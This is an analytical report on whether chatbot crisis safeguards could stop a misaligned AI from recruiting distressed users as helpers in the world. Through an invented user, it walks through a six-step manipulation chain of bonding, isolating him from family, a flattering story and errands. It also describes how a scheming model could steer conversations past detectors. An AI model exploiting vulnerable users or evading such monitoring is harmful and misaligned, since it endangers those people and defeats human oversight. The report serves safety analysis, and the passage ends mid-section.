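# Crisis Safeguards in Chatbots as a Barrier to Exploitation by a Misaligned AI

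## What would a chatbot safeguard have to stop?

Crisis safeguards are measures that chatbot companies take when a user seems to be in distress. Most date from 2024 or later and are meant to prevent suicide, self-harm and delusion. They include software that scans messages for signs of danger, rules about how a chatbot should answer, parental controls, age prediction, crisis-line numbers and alerts to a relative or friend.

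AI safety researchers worry about a different danger, that the AI itself will cause harm. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, deliberately or not. Such a model might need people to do things for it in the world, and a person in crisis may be easier to recruit than someone whose life is going well. The recruiting would happen in a conversation between a chatbot and a distressed person, which is where crisis safeguards operate, so the safeguards might hinder it even though nobody designed them for that purpose.

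In a chatbot's crisis safeguards, a detector is a classifier, usually a small separate model, that reads a conversation and flags it when it finds signs of distress or danger. A router selects which model answers a message, and can move a sensitive conversation from the usual chat model to a more careful one, called the destination model. Safe-messaging rules govern the wording of the answer, for instance by ruling out any description of suicide methods. Referral means pointing the user to human help, such as a crisis line or a clinician, which the user must then contact. Escalation means passing the case to a company reviewer, a parent, a contact the user chose in advance, or the police, so that someone else knows about it even if the user doesn't seek help.

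### Why an AI would need people

A language model produces text, but many tasks require physical action. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how an AI agent (a system that acts on its own through software tools) could get around this limit when committing a crime by hiring people on gig platforms such as Upwork. The agent gains the use of whatever those people can do, including driving a car or meeting someone face to face. RentAHuman is a website made for AI agents to hire people for errands, and its founder counted 10,000 users within 48 hours, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Early jobs included holding up a sign in a crowded place for $100 and collecting a parcel from a post office. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick. By December 2026, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* page advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but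 that figure doesn't measure how many people are actually working or how many jobs they have done.

An AI that can hire people might still target people in crisis, mostly because money buys little beyond ordinary errands. A stranger hired for $100 can refuse an odd request or report it, and RentAHuman holds payments in escrow, which leaves a trail. Someone emotionally attached to the AI might do what the stranger would turn down, keep quiet about it and come back the next day. A chat model in an ordinary consumer app may also have no money, so it could only offer conversation. Still, the more an AI can pay for, the less it gains from exploiting anyone, and the worry narrows to tasks that are secret, illegal or drawn out.

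The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs that operators are losing the ability to correct an AI system. It lists exploiting vulnerable users under "manipulation" and recruiting human assistance under "unauthorized resource acquisition". The institute finds some evidence for all seven signs but concedes that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. The scenario considered here combines exploitation and recruitment. From here on, "exploitation" means using a person's crisis or dependence to get them to act for the AI, and a "helper" is a person who carries out tasks in the world for it.

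### The critical path

Research on insiders, meaning employees who use their access to harm their employer or country, comes closest to explaining in detail how a troubled person ends up serving someone else's goals. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes a path with four elements.

The first element is a predisposition, which may be a psychiatric illness or a drinking problem, trouble getting on with others, a history of broken rules, or risky acquaintances. The second is a stressor, which may be personal, professional or financial. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 78 percent of insiders had been through at least one bad event at work before contacting a foreign government. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, did most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, not long after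 his mother's sudden death. The third element is concerning behaviour that other people can see, such as absences, arguments or security violations. The last is a poor response from the organisation, which is often inattention, though harsh treatment can do as much damage. One chief information officer, dismissed for monitoring executives' communications, hacked the company several years later and blamed the humiliating way its security staff had treated him.

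Risk rises as these factors accumulate, roughly in that order. But Shaw and Sellers write that even when all four are present, mitigating factors or a good intervention can take a person off the path.

The model is a weak forecasting tool, and its developers describe the ability to predict who will do harm as not well established. The evidence is retrospective and comes from people whom investigators caught. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Wilder, 2017) reports that US authorities arrested 20 people for espionage in 1984 and 1985, two peak years, and that more than 1.2 million Americans held active top secret clearances in 2015. Because spies are so rare, nearly everybody who shows the warning signs is harmless.

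The model is most useful for explaining why timing matters. Wilder's own account has three ingredients: personality, crisis and opportunity. In a crisis, a person fixates on the present trouble, a state Wilder calls "tunnel vision", and loses sight of long-term consequences. An offer that would ordinarily look absurd starts to look like the only way out.

LeTellier (2023), who recruited a dozen or so foreign sources for the CIA, recalls in *Red Flags Reimagined* that many of them had already decided, consciously or not, to do anything that would better their situation. The recruiter's job was to wait for the critical event and then make the right pitch. Wilder describes recruiters who, instead of waiting, deliberately deepen a target's crisis, for example by running up the target's debts.

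LeTellier argues that the critical event that makes someone recruitable is also when an offer of help does the most good, so employers should find struggling staff early "and then, actually, deliver that assistance." Wilder likewise recommends medical support for troubled employees, and job placement and financial counselling for those who are leaving. A person in crisis is looking for a way out, which either a recruiter or a source of help can provide.

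Not all of this applies to chatbots. A typical user has no secrets to sell, but an AI that wants a parcel collected or an account opened doesn't need someone with a clearance, so the pool of useful people is far larger. A typical user also has no security office watching, so the response that decides whether they leave the path has to come from family and friends or from the company that runs the chatbot, which in effect responds through its crisis safeguards.

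Many people in this condition talk to chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an imminent threat to the user's safety. At 100 million conversations a day, which they consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, that rate would mean about 300,000 such conversations daily. They also found that conversations with more vulnerable users more often risked distorting those users' beliefs, judgments or actions. This is a correlation within single conversations on one company's product, so it cannot show that vulnerability caused the higher risk.

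### Six steps and an invented user

Espionage cases suggest a chain of six steps by which a misaligned model could turn someone in crisis into a helper:

1. noticing the vulnerability
2. building a bond
3. cutting the person off from others
4. offering a new account of their situation
5. asking for a first task
6. keeping them loyal

Martin, an invented user, is 47. He lost his job as a warehouse manager in March, and his wife left in May. He opens a chatbot to fix his CV, and at two in the morning he mentions that he has not told his brother about either event. The chatbot needs no skill to notice that he is vulnerable, because he has told it what happened. A human recruiter has to infer trouble from outward signs such as frequent job changes.

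Martin comes back every night. The chatbot is always available, remembers his brother's name and never gets bored, and within a few weeks he is telling it things he tells nobody else. Such attachment is one of four risk factors that Sharma and colleagues rated. Attachment and a habit of treating the AI as an authority had the strongest links to signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief or acted against their own values.

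When Martin's brother finally rings, the call goes badly. The chatbot agrees that the brother has never understood Martin and suggests avoiding him for a while. Sharon Scranage, a CIA secretary who arrived at a post in Africa in 1983, was isolated more brutally. Wilder recounts that a man she met two days after arriving drew her into an affair, used affection and threats to separate her from her colleagues, and attacked her trust in her manager until she looked to the man for protection. Some chatbot users would have few supportive relationships left to lose. Sharma and colleagues found that in about a quarter of the conversations showing moderate or severe reliance on Claude, the user's other sources of support had already collapsed.

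Next the chatbot has to give Martin a story about why he lost his job. It suggests that the firm got rid of him because he noticed things, and that people who notice things are rare and needed. Jeffrey Carney, a US Air Force linguist in West Berlin, heard something similar in 1983. After a night of drinking alone and contemplating suicide, he crossed into East Berlin to defect, and the officers who received him told him he could be "a soldier on the Invisible Front". Chatbots have already told users such stories without a spymaster directing them to. *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects press reports of them. ChatGPT told a mechanic that he was "the spark bearer" in a war between darkness and light, and told a woman going through a breakup that it was her job to bring a "sacred system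 version" of it online.

The chatbot first asks Martin to do a small task, which is to register a web-hosting account in his own name, since the chatbot has no name to register. This takes ten minutes. The East Germans gave Carney a bigger task when they sent him back to his base as a spy, but both men could see what they were asked to do as a way of earning their place.

After that, the work is mostly reassurance. According to Wilder, handlers try to keep an agent stable so that the spying can last as long as possible, and the agent often feels the relationship intensely. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, complained in letters to his handlers about their silence. Martin gets praise, more errands and a reason to keep them private. He also feels better. Carney said that espionage gave him back his pride and a sense of purpose. Martin now has a purpose too, and may sound less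 distressed in August than he did in May, so a detector that looks for distress could miss him.

Real cases can skip steps in this chain or follow them in a different order. Carney, for example, volunteered, and nobody had spotted or courted him before he walked across the border.

### With a plan or without one

Martin's story reads the same whether or not anything in the model resembles a plan, but the two possibilities call for different defences.

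In deliberate exploitation, the model has an aim, chooses Martin because he is reachable and useful, and works through the steps to get the account opened. It would also have reason to hide this. The Institute for Security and Technology uses the term "scheming" for covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned.

Unplanned exploitation can happen without the model having any aim. Developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model (a preference model) to predict those ratings, and then train the chat model to give answers that score well. If lonely people rate flattery and closeness highly, training can strengthen both. The bond, the isolation and the flattering story then develop because people liked each of these, and the chatbot may also make a request if the story seems to call for one.

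The evidence that training pushes this way is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. But when they used an Anthropic preference model to choose the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, the share of troubling answers did not change much.

The cases on the public record so far look unplanned. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think advanced AI is likely to kill everyone and so have good reason to point out a plot, say that chatbots do not appear to be exploiting people strategically. They observe that when ChatGPT has strong influence over a hedge fund manager, it does not get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it more. There is less evidence of deliberate exploitation, and it comes mainly from experiments in which training led models to single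 out susceptible users. The closest real case is probably that of Jonathan Gavalas, a Gemini user whose family has sued Google over his death, but even those events can be explained without a plan.

The two forms should also look different to an observer. Unplanned exploitation tends to produce requests that serve no one, such as bringing a sacred version of ChatGPT online, and the flattery is visible whether or not a detector is running. Planned exploitation would produce requests that are useful to the model, and the model could also steer Martin away from topics likely to be flagged. A safeguard might therefore work well against unplanned exploitation but badly against planned exploitation.

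The people who designed crisis safeguards had neither in mind. *Manipulating minds*, a report by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer for RAND, a policy research institute, treats chatbot-induced psychosis as a security question and points out that it has mainly been discussed as a matter of public or mental health. According to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, they expect limited near-term harm and are more concerned about targeted manipulation and about future, more advanced systems. A health measure is designed on the assumption that the danger lies in the user's state of mind and that the chatbot is at worst careless. It looks for signs that Martin might hurt himself. To stop his exploitation, it would have to react to a conversation in which Martin is in better spirits than he has been for months, nobody mentions suicide, and he opens a web-hosting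 account.

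## How do chatbots detect distress and change their answers?

Three months before he opens the web-hosting account, Martin tells a chatbot that he can't see a reason to be here any more. It is past two in the morning, and his wife left that week. Crisis safeguards are meant to catch messages like this. Suppose the chatbot is ChatGPT. Its maker, OpenAI, has described what happens next in blog posts and help pages published over more than a year, but no single one covers the whole process.

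### From the message to the answer

The detector runs first. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. A classifier of this kind typically gives each message a score, and it doesn't write any text itself. If the score passes a threshold set by the company's staff, the message gets a flag that Martin doesn't see.

According to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the router, which comes next, uses the context of the conversation, so Martin's earlier messages that night can count as well as his last one. OpenAI doesn't specify how far back that context goes. Neither the detector nor the router has information about what Martin doesn't mention, such as the fact that he has stopped eating.

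The destination model writes the reply. It presumably receives the conversation so far, since it could not continue the conversation otherwise. The wording of its replies, including any mention of a crisis line, depends on its training. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained the model to refer users to the 988 hotline in the United States or to Samaritans in the United Kingdom.

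Classifiers then check the reply, and the system blocks it if they detect a violation of the rules the model was trained to follow. The settings are stricter for minors and for people who haven't logged in. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it had failed to block some replies because a classifier underestimated their severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

This last check is the only one that examines the chatbot's words instead of the user's, so it matters most if the chatbot is the source of the danger. But it can only block what the rules prohibit. Giving Martin instructions for self-harm would clearly break those rules, but advising him to stop ringing his brother might not.

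### Rules that began with newspapers

Safe-messaging rules are older than chatbots. In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides in the United States rose after newspapers ran front-page stories about a suicide. He called this the Werther effect, after the Goethe novel whose hero young readers had reportedly imitated. In 1987, after dramatic press coverage of suicides on the Vienna underground, an Austrian suicide-prevention association gave journalists guidelines on how to report them. Coverage became less dramatic, and suicides and attempts on the underground fell by more than 80 percent within half a year. This evidence comes from one city and has no comparison group, but other countries adopted the idea. In 2000 the World Health Organization published its own media guide, advising journalists to leave out the method and place, avoid presenting suicide as a solution, and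 tell readers where to find help.

A newspaper has thousands of readers, a few of whom may be at risk, while a chatbot answers one person who may be in danger at that moment and will write back. Chatbot companies have therefore kept the rules against describing methods and for directing people to help, and have added rules about how to behave in a conversation. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. In an undated protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic describes training Claude to respond with empathy, refer people to trained helpers and encourage them to contact someone they trust. The protocol credits "evidence-based frameworks" but does not name any.

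In October 2025 OpenAI extended its published rules for model behaviour beyond suicide. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the model should support and respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be connected with distress, respond safely to possible delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks them, explains that it is there to add to what other people give them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

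Two of these additions apply to Martin's later months, when the chatbot in his story told him to avoid his brother and gave him a flattering theory about why he lost his job. A model that followed the October rules would do neither, which would make it much harder for events to lead to the web-hosting account. This is the best reason to expect crisis safeguards to hinder unplanned exploitation.

Google has a rule that would address this risk more directly, but it applies only to minors. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) lists protections for younger users of Google's chatbot Gemini, which include avoiding language that simulates intimacy or expresses needs. An AI that wants a favour eventually has to express a need. OpenAI likewise asks its models to take extra care with teenagers who want them to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. Neither protection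 would cover Martin, who is 47.

### How a rule gets into a model

The quickest way to give a model a rule is to put it in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic includes guidance on sensitive conversations in the system prompt for Claude.ai, its consumer app, and publishes the text. A company can change a system prompt without retraining the model, but the rule applies only where that prompt is used, and the model may not always follow it.

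Companies also train the model itself to respond appropriately. In reinforcement learning, Anthropic rewards Claude for appropriate answers, judging them partly by people's ratings and partly by data that the company generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. OpenAI uses detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to describe sensitive conversations and good and bad responses to them. It uses these guides both to train the model and to evaluate it afterwards. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's. They agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even a model that learned perfectly would be following a slightly imprecise standard.

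A published behaviour specification sets out in ordinary language what training should achieve. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, the Model Spec, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The opening principles of the *Model Spec* (2025) include maximising users' freedom and minimising harm, which conflict when a user is suicidal. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists two rules on the subject. "Do not encourage self-harm" is fixed, and "Support users in mental health discussions" is a user-level rule, meaning a default that the user can change. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude and supplements it with narrower guidelines on topics such as medical advice.

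These documents affect the model's answer to Martin through what it learned from them, and it doesn't have to look any of them up when he writes. OpenAI has developed two relevant training methods.

### Safe completions and deliberative alignment

Suppose Martin asks how many of his sleeping tablets he can take. He may have insomnia and want to know the safe dose, or he may be planning to kill himself. Without a way to tell which, a model that has learned only to comply or refuse can harm him either way. A full answer could help him kill himself, while a flat refusal could leave him without support when he may have just hinted that he is suicidal.

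OpenAI uses safe completions to avoid this choice. The training is based more on the model's answer than on the user's request, and it teaches the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, often by giving a partial or general answer. The reply to Martin could tell him to keep to the prescribed dose and ring a pharmacist with any doubts, leave out any figure that would be useful for an overdose, and ask him directly whether he is thinking of hurting himself. Because he said earlier that he saw no reason to be here, the model should be more cautious with his question about tablets than if a stranger had asked it.

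The method leaves out the dangerous part of an answer, so it has nothing to remove from the instructions Martin follows when he registers a web-hosting account in August.

OpenAI uses deliberative alignment to teach the text of its safety rules to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In older safety training, a model has to infer the rules from many examples of good and bad answers. In the first stage of deliberative alignment, a model works through practice requests with the relevant rules in its prompt, producing reasoning that refers to them. The developers then remove the rules from the prompt and train on the reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the rules unaided. In the second stage, another model with access to the rules grades new answers, and those grades are used as the reward.

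Before replying to Martin, a reasoning model can recall what the policy on suicide requires and consider whether his message falls under it. OpenAI reports that in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick, so in September 2025 it chose to route conversations with people in distress to them.

### Routing since September 2025

ChatGPT already had a router that sent easy questions to a quick chat model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. On 2 September OpenAI announced that the router would soon also send conversations in which the system detected signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked.

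Testing began later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that the switch happened message by message and was temporary. Martin's message about seeing no reason to be here might go to the careful model, and his next question, about his CV, might go back to the usual one. ChatGPT would name the active model if he asked, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model* pointed out that users were not otherwise notified.

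The trigger had also widened from acute distress, the term used in the announcement, to what Turley called "sensitive and emotional topics". Users who examined the system found that some messages went to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". One technical review found that harmless emotional messages often went there, as did questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness. OpenAI had not announced that such questions were a trigger, and many users disliked the whole arrangement, but this trigger could be useful against exploitation. When a chatbot tells someone that they have been chosen for a mission, the conversation often turns to what the chatbot really is, so a detector that reacts to that subject could flag the conversation even when the user feels wonderful.

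On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its quick default model, to handle distress better, according to *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI then began routing sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead, because it answered faster, if users had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. Users already talking to GPT-5 Instant presumably noticed no difference, but the switch affected those who had chosen another model, such as the older GPT-4o, which was notorious for flattery.

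Most of this arrangement has since gone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the sequence:

- On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped switching users of its Free and Go plans to a reasoning model for hard questions.
- On 13 February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, together with both the Instant and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, so the destinations it had named in 2025 no longer exist there.
- On 14 September 2026 it ended the switching for hard questions on the Plus and Pro plans, but added that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes."

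An October 2026 version of OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* repeated that assurance. By late November, OpenAI had removed the whole paragraph, which also explained that ordinary switching had ended. This looks more like removing an outdated notice than ending safety switching, and OpenAI hasn't announced that safety switching has ended.

Safety routing therefore probably still exists in late 2026, but little else about it is certain. OpenAI no longer names the destination model. "Safety" might refer to distress, but it could also include requests about biological weapons or hacking, which the company checks separately. The October assurance appeared in a passage about Plus and Pro plans, so it may not cover free users, who are far more numerous.

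A switch may not bring in a different model. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that the same model now produces both instant answers and longer reasoning for Plus and Pro users. Moving Martin to "reasoning" could then mean that the same model spends more time on its reply. OpenAI seems to rely mainly on the chat model being good enough by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety documentation for that month's release, reports tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for the vast majority of use.

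This is arguably an improvement for someone who is suicidal, because a good answer no longer depends on a detector flagging their distress first. But it is a drawback if the chat model is misaligned. In September 2025, Martin's message could have gone to a different model from the one that had befriended him, but in late 2026 that same model may well answer it.

OpenAI has also added a stricter response for people who seem dangerous to others. According to *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce?*, a November 2026 report from the Polish technology site Chip.pl, ChatGPT may end a conversation in extreme cases when a user keeps returning to violence or fixates on harming people. Repeated episodes can get the account temporarily suspended.

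### Notes from earlier conversations

A system that checks each message on its own can miss warning signs from earlier chats. In June, Martin might open a new chat and ask something that sounds ordinary to anyone who doesn't know what he wrote in May. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published on 14 May, introduced safety summaries to address this.

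A safety summary is a short factual note about something in an earlier conversation that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. For Martin, it might record that he had recently separated from his wife and had written that he saw no reason to be here. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, and OpenAI separately trained ChatGPT to use them. OpenAI keeps each summary "only for a limited time", which it does not specify, and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much of the past to include and how long it should influence answers. The summaries are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory, which is used to personalise replies.

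In OpenAI's own evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so an error in a summary could occasionally carry over into a person's later chats.

The kind of exploitation Martin suffers takes weeks, and safety summaries are the only part of the system that carries information from one week to the next. But they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI mentions biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions. A note that the chatbot had spent most of June persuading a lonely man not to see his brother would fall outside all of these topics. By August, the note from May might also have expired.

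### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic separates detection from the answer more cleanly. On Claude.ai, a suicide and self-harm classifier scans active conversations. When it flags one, a banner with crisis services appears. Anthropic doesn't mention any change of model, and Claude goes on answering according to its training and system prompt. The banner and Claude's answer are therefore largely independent, so if either the classifier or Claude misreads Martin, the other may still respond appropriately.

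According to Anthropic, the classifier also reacts when someone asks how to help a friend in distress, or when a conversation centres on fiction about suicide. Anthropic can apply it this broadly because an unnecessary banner barely inconveniences a novelist, whereas an unnecessary change of model alters the conversation itself.

The difference from ChatGPT matters most for the crisis line. In the system OpenAI described in August 2025, the chat model mentioned the line in its reply, so a misaligned model could leave it out. On Claude.ai, separate software displays the banner, and Claude has no obvious way to prevent this except by steering the conversation so that the classifier doesn't flag it.

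Jones Bell and Richardson write that Gemini shows a "Help is available" panel when a conversation suggests a crisis, and that the option to contact a hotline then stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Google has also trained Gemini to encourage people to seek help and not to reinforce false beliefs. It is unclear what triggers the panel, but they write that "Gemini recognizes" a crisis and that Google has been training the model to do so, and they don't mention a separate classifier. If Gemini itself triggers the panel, it is closer to ChatGPT's referral, which is part of its reply, than to Anthropic's banner.

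### Inside and outside the chat model

OpenAI distinguishes model-level behaviour from system-level protections, such as reminders to take a break after a long session. The same division works for all three companies, although some measures fall between the two because a separate component starts them and the chat model must complete them.

| Where it sits | Measure | Company | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
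| Trained into the chat model | Safe-messaging habits | All three | Withhold methods or avoid validating self-harm, and point to help |
| Trained into the chat model | Rules on relationships and delusions | OpenAI; Google on false beliefs | Encourage contact with other people and avoid confirming ungrounded beliefs |
| Trained into the chat model | Safe completions | OpenAI | Answer the safe part of a request |
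| Trained into the chat model | Deliberative alignment | OpenAI, in reasoning models | Recall the written rules before answering |
| Partly outside | System prompt | Anthropic | Staff write the instructions; the chat model has to follow them |
| Partly outside | Safety summaries | OpenAI | A safety model writes the note; the chat model has to use it |
| Partly outside | Destination model | OpenAI | Answers flagged messages; may now be the chat model with more time to reason |
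| Unclear | "Help is available" panel | Google | Offers a hotline; Google doesn't specify what triggers it |
| Outside the chat model | Detector and router | OpenAI | Flag a message and choose which model answers |
| Outside the chat model | Classifiers that read replies | OpenAI | Block a reply that breaks the rules |
| Outside the chat model | Suicide and self-harm classifier | Anthropic | Triggers a banner with crisis services |
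| Outside the chat model | Break reminders | OpenAI | Interrupt long sessions |

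## When do the safeguards bring in another person?

Most of the measures described so far change only what Martin sees on his screen. A detector may flag his message and a more careful model may answer it, but if he then closes his laptop, nobody he knows will have learned about it. This leaves him isolated, which benefits a recruiter.

Someone who contacts Martin could interrupt this without knowing anything about AI. If his brother calls in August and hears about a web-hosting account, he will probably ask what it is for, which neither Martin nor the chatbot has any reason to do. Contact can also backfire, as his brother's earlier call did.

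Chatbot companies can involve another person in several ways, from showing a phone number to contacting the police. The last column of the table matters most because, by August, Martin is in good spirits and doesn't talk about self-harm or violence.

| Measure | Who must act first | What the outsider learns | Could it start without talk of self-harm or violence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis-line banner in Claude | The user, by contacting the helpline | Whatever the user tells them | Yes, emotional distress may be enough |
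| ChatGPT's alerts to parents | Parent and teenager, by linking their accounts | The type of concern, without a transcript | Only for signs of disordered eating |
| Age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens | Nobody | Nothing, unless a parent has linked accounts | Yes, but it changes the rules and contacts nobody |
| Trusted Contact in ChatGPT | The user, by naming someone who then accepts | That suicide came up in a worrying way | No |
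| OpenAI's reports to the police | OpenAI's staff | Whatever OpenAI passes on, which can include the account | Not under the published policy for adults |

### Crisis lines

The mildest measure is to give the user a crisis line's phone number. In 2024 Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, added a pop-up that pointed people to a crisis line, and Anthropic's banner in Claude works similarly. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner may appear when a conversation touches on emotional distress, suicide or self-harm. So Martin's late-night messages about his job and his wife could trigger it even if he had never written that he saw no reason to be here.

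The helplines come from ThroughLine, whose directory covers more than 170 countries. The banner can also lead to a short safety plan from Koko, a non-profit, in which users write down their own warning signs, what helps them cope and whom they can contact. If a chatbot is steering a man away from his family, listing his brother as a contact might help him more than a helpline number.

What happens next depends on Martin. He can dismiss the banner, and it won't reappear for about two hours, which could easily cover the rest of a late-night conversation. If he calls the helpline, Anthropic doesn't send it any information about his chats. He would presumably talk about his wife and his job, and he has little reason to mention a chatbot that makes him feel better. Helplines generally keep calls confidential, so his brother wouldn't hear about the call unless the person on the line believed Martin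 was in immediate danger.

Anthropic says studies consistently find that crisis counselling reduces distress. It doesn't name the studies, and they would concern people who had already reached a counsellor. A banner can hinder exploitation only if people who see it contact someone, and Anthropic's page includes no figure for how many do.

### Alerts to parents

When the company sends an alert, it contacts another person, so a teenager in trouble doesn't have to. Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), and OpenAI followed on 29 September.

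OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes when the company alerts a parent. A parent and a teenager first link their accounts, with one inviting the other. If automated systems detect signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If the reviewers find acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms and considers that better than staying silent.

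The parent learns the type of concern but doesn't get the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, its support staff can't provide a transcript either. A mother might learn that her daughter could be thinking about self-harm, but she would have to ask to find out that a chatbot had advised the girl to drop her friends.

OpenAI widened the triggers twice in 2026. An update of 13 July added alerts for parents when the company bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. The update appears in English in *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of OpenAI's launch post. In August, OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). A teenager who happily ran errands for a chatbot would not trigger any of these alerts.

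The optional settings might protect against exploitation better than the alerts, because they don't depend on a detector. Parents can set quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT at all, and can switch off its memory. Using both settings would make it harder for a teenager to become as attached to a chatbot as Martin did.

All of this requires linked accounts. The parent or the teenager can end the link at any time, although OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18 or older. Many families may never link their accounts. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI introduces ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ as AI safety concerns mount* cites a Pew Research Center survey in which roughly 42 percent of US parents of teenagers said they hadn't talked to their children about chatbots. The advocacy group Common Sense Media has tested whether the alerts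 arrive when accounts are linked.

### Age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens

A teenager can also give a false age when signing up. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating ages itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals its model uses, including how long an account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user talks about. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it applies the teenage settings.

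Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can appeal through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once Persona confirms a user's age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account.

ChatGPT does not notify a relative or counsellor when it applies its stricter rules for teenagers. Age prediction only decides which rules apply. The stricter set has been called ChatGPT for Teens since 18 August 2026, and users enter it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. There, OpenAI tells its model not to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The app also reminds teenagers to take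 breaks and repeatedly identifies ChatGPT as an AI.

Like Google's rules for younger Gemini users, these apply even when the user is cheerful, and they target the bond that a recruiter would need. That makes them more relevant to exploitation than most measures triggered by a crisis, provided the model follows them. If age prediction mistook Martin for a teenager, he would have better protection against an overly intimate chatbot than he has at 47. He could lose that protection by taking a selfie to prove his age, and a chatbot could suggest that he do so to get him back on the adult settings.

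### Trusted Contact

OpenAI extended its alerts to adults on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe how the feature works. If Martin chose his brother, it would go as follows:

1. Martin opens the settings and names his brother. He can have only one trusted contact, who must be an adult.
2. His brother receives an invitation and has one week to accept it.
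3. Some time later, an automated system detects that Martin may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. ChatGPT tells Martin that it may notify his brother. It encourages him to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin the conversation.
5. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers judge that the concern may be serious, his brother receives a short message asking him to check in. It mentions that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and includes nothing from the chat.

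Unless Martin receives the notice, nobody reviews the conversation and his brother hears nothing. This respects Martin's privacy and gives him the chance to ring his brother first. But he then knows that a call may be coming while he still has the chatbot open, and a chatbot trying to keep his brother away could suggest what Martin should tell him. OpenAI also invites users to ask ChatGPT for their trusted contact status. The chat model can apparently look this up, so a misaligned model might be able to tell which users have no trusted contact.

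The feature could have helped Martin a great deal in May. His message about seeing no reason to be here might have prompted his brother to call that same night, before the chatbot had spent weeks becoming his confidant. But Martin would have had to name his brother as a contact beforehand, and he hadn't even told him about losing his job. People who hide their troubles from their families are probably among the least likely to sign up.

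By August nothing would trigger an alert, because the feature responds only to talk of suicide. If an alert did go out for some other reason, such as a bad night, his brother would get advice on what to say. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* offers sample questions about how the person feels and whether they are thinking of ending their life. None of them is about what the chatbot has been telling the person, although "What has been going on?" might bring it out.

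### Finding the feature

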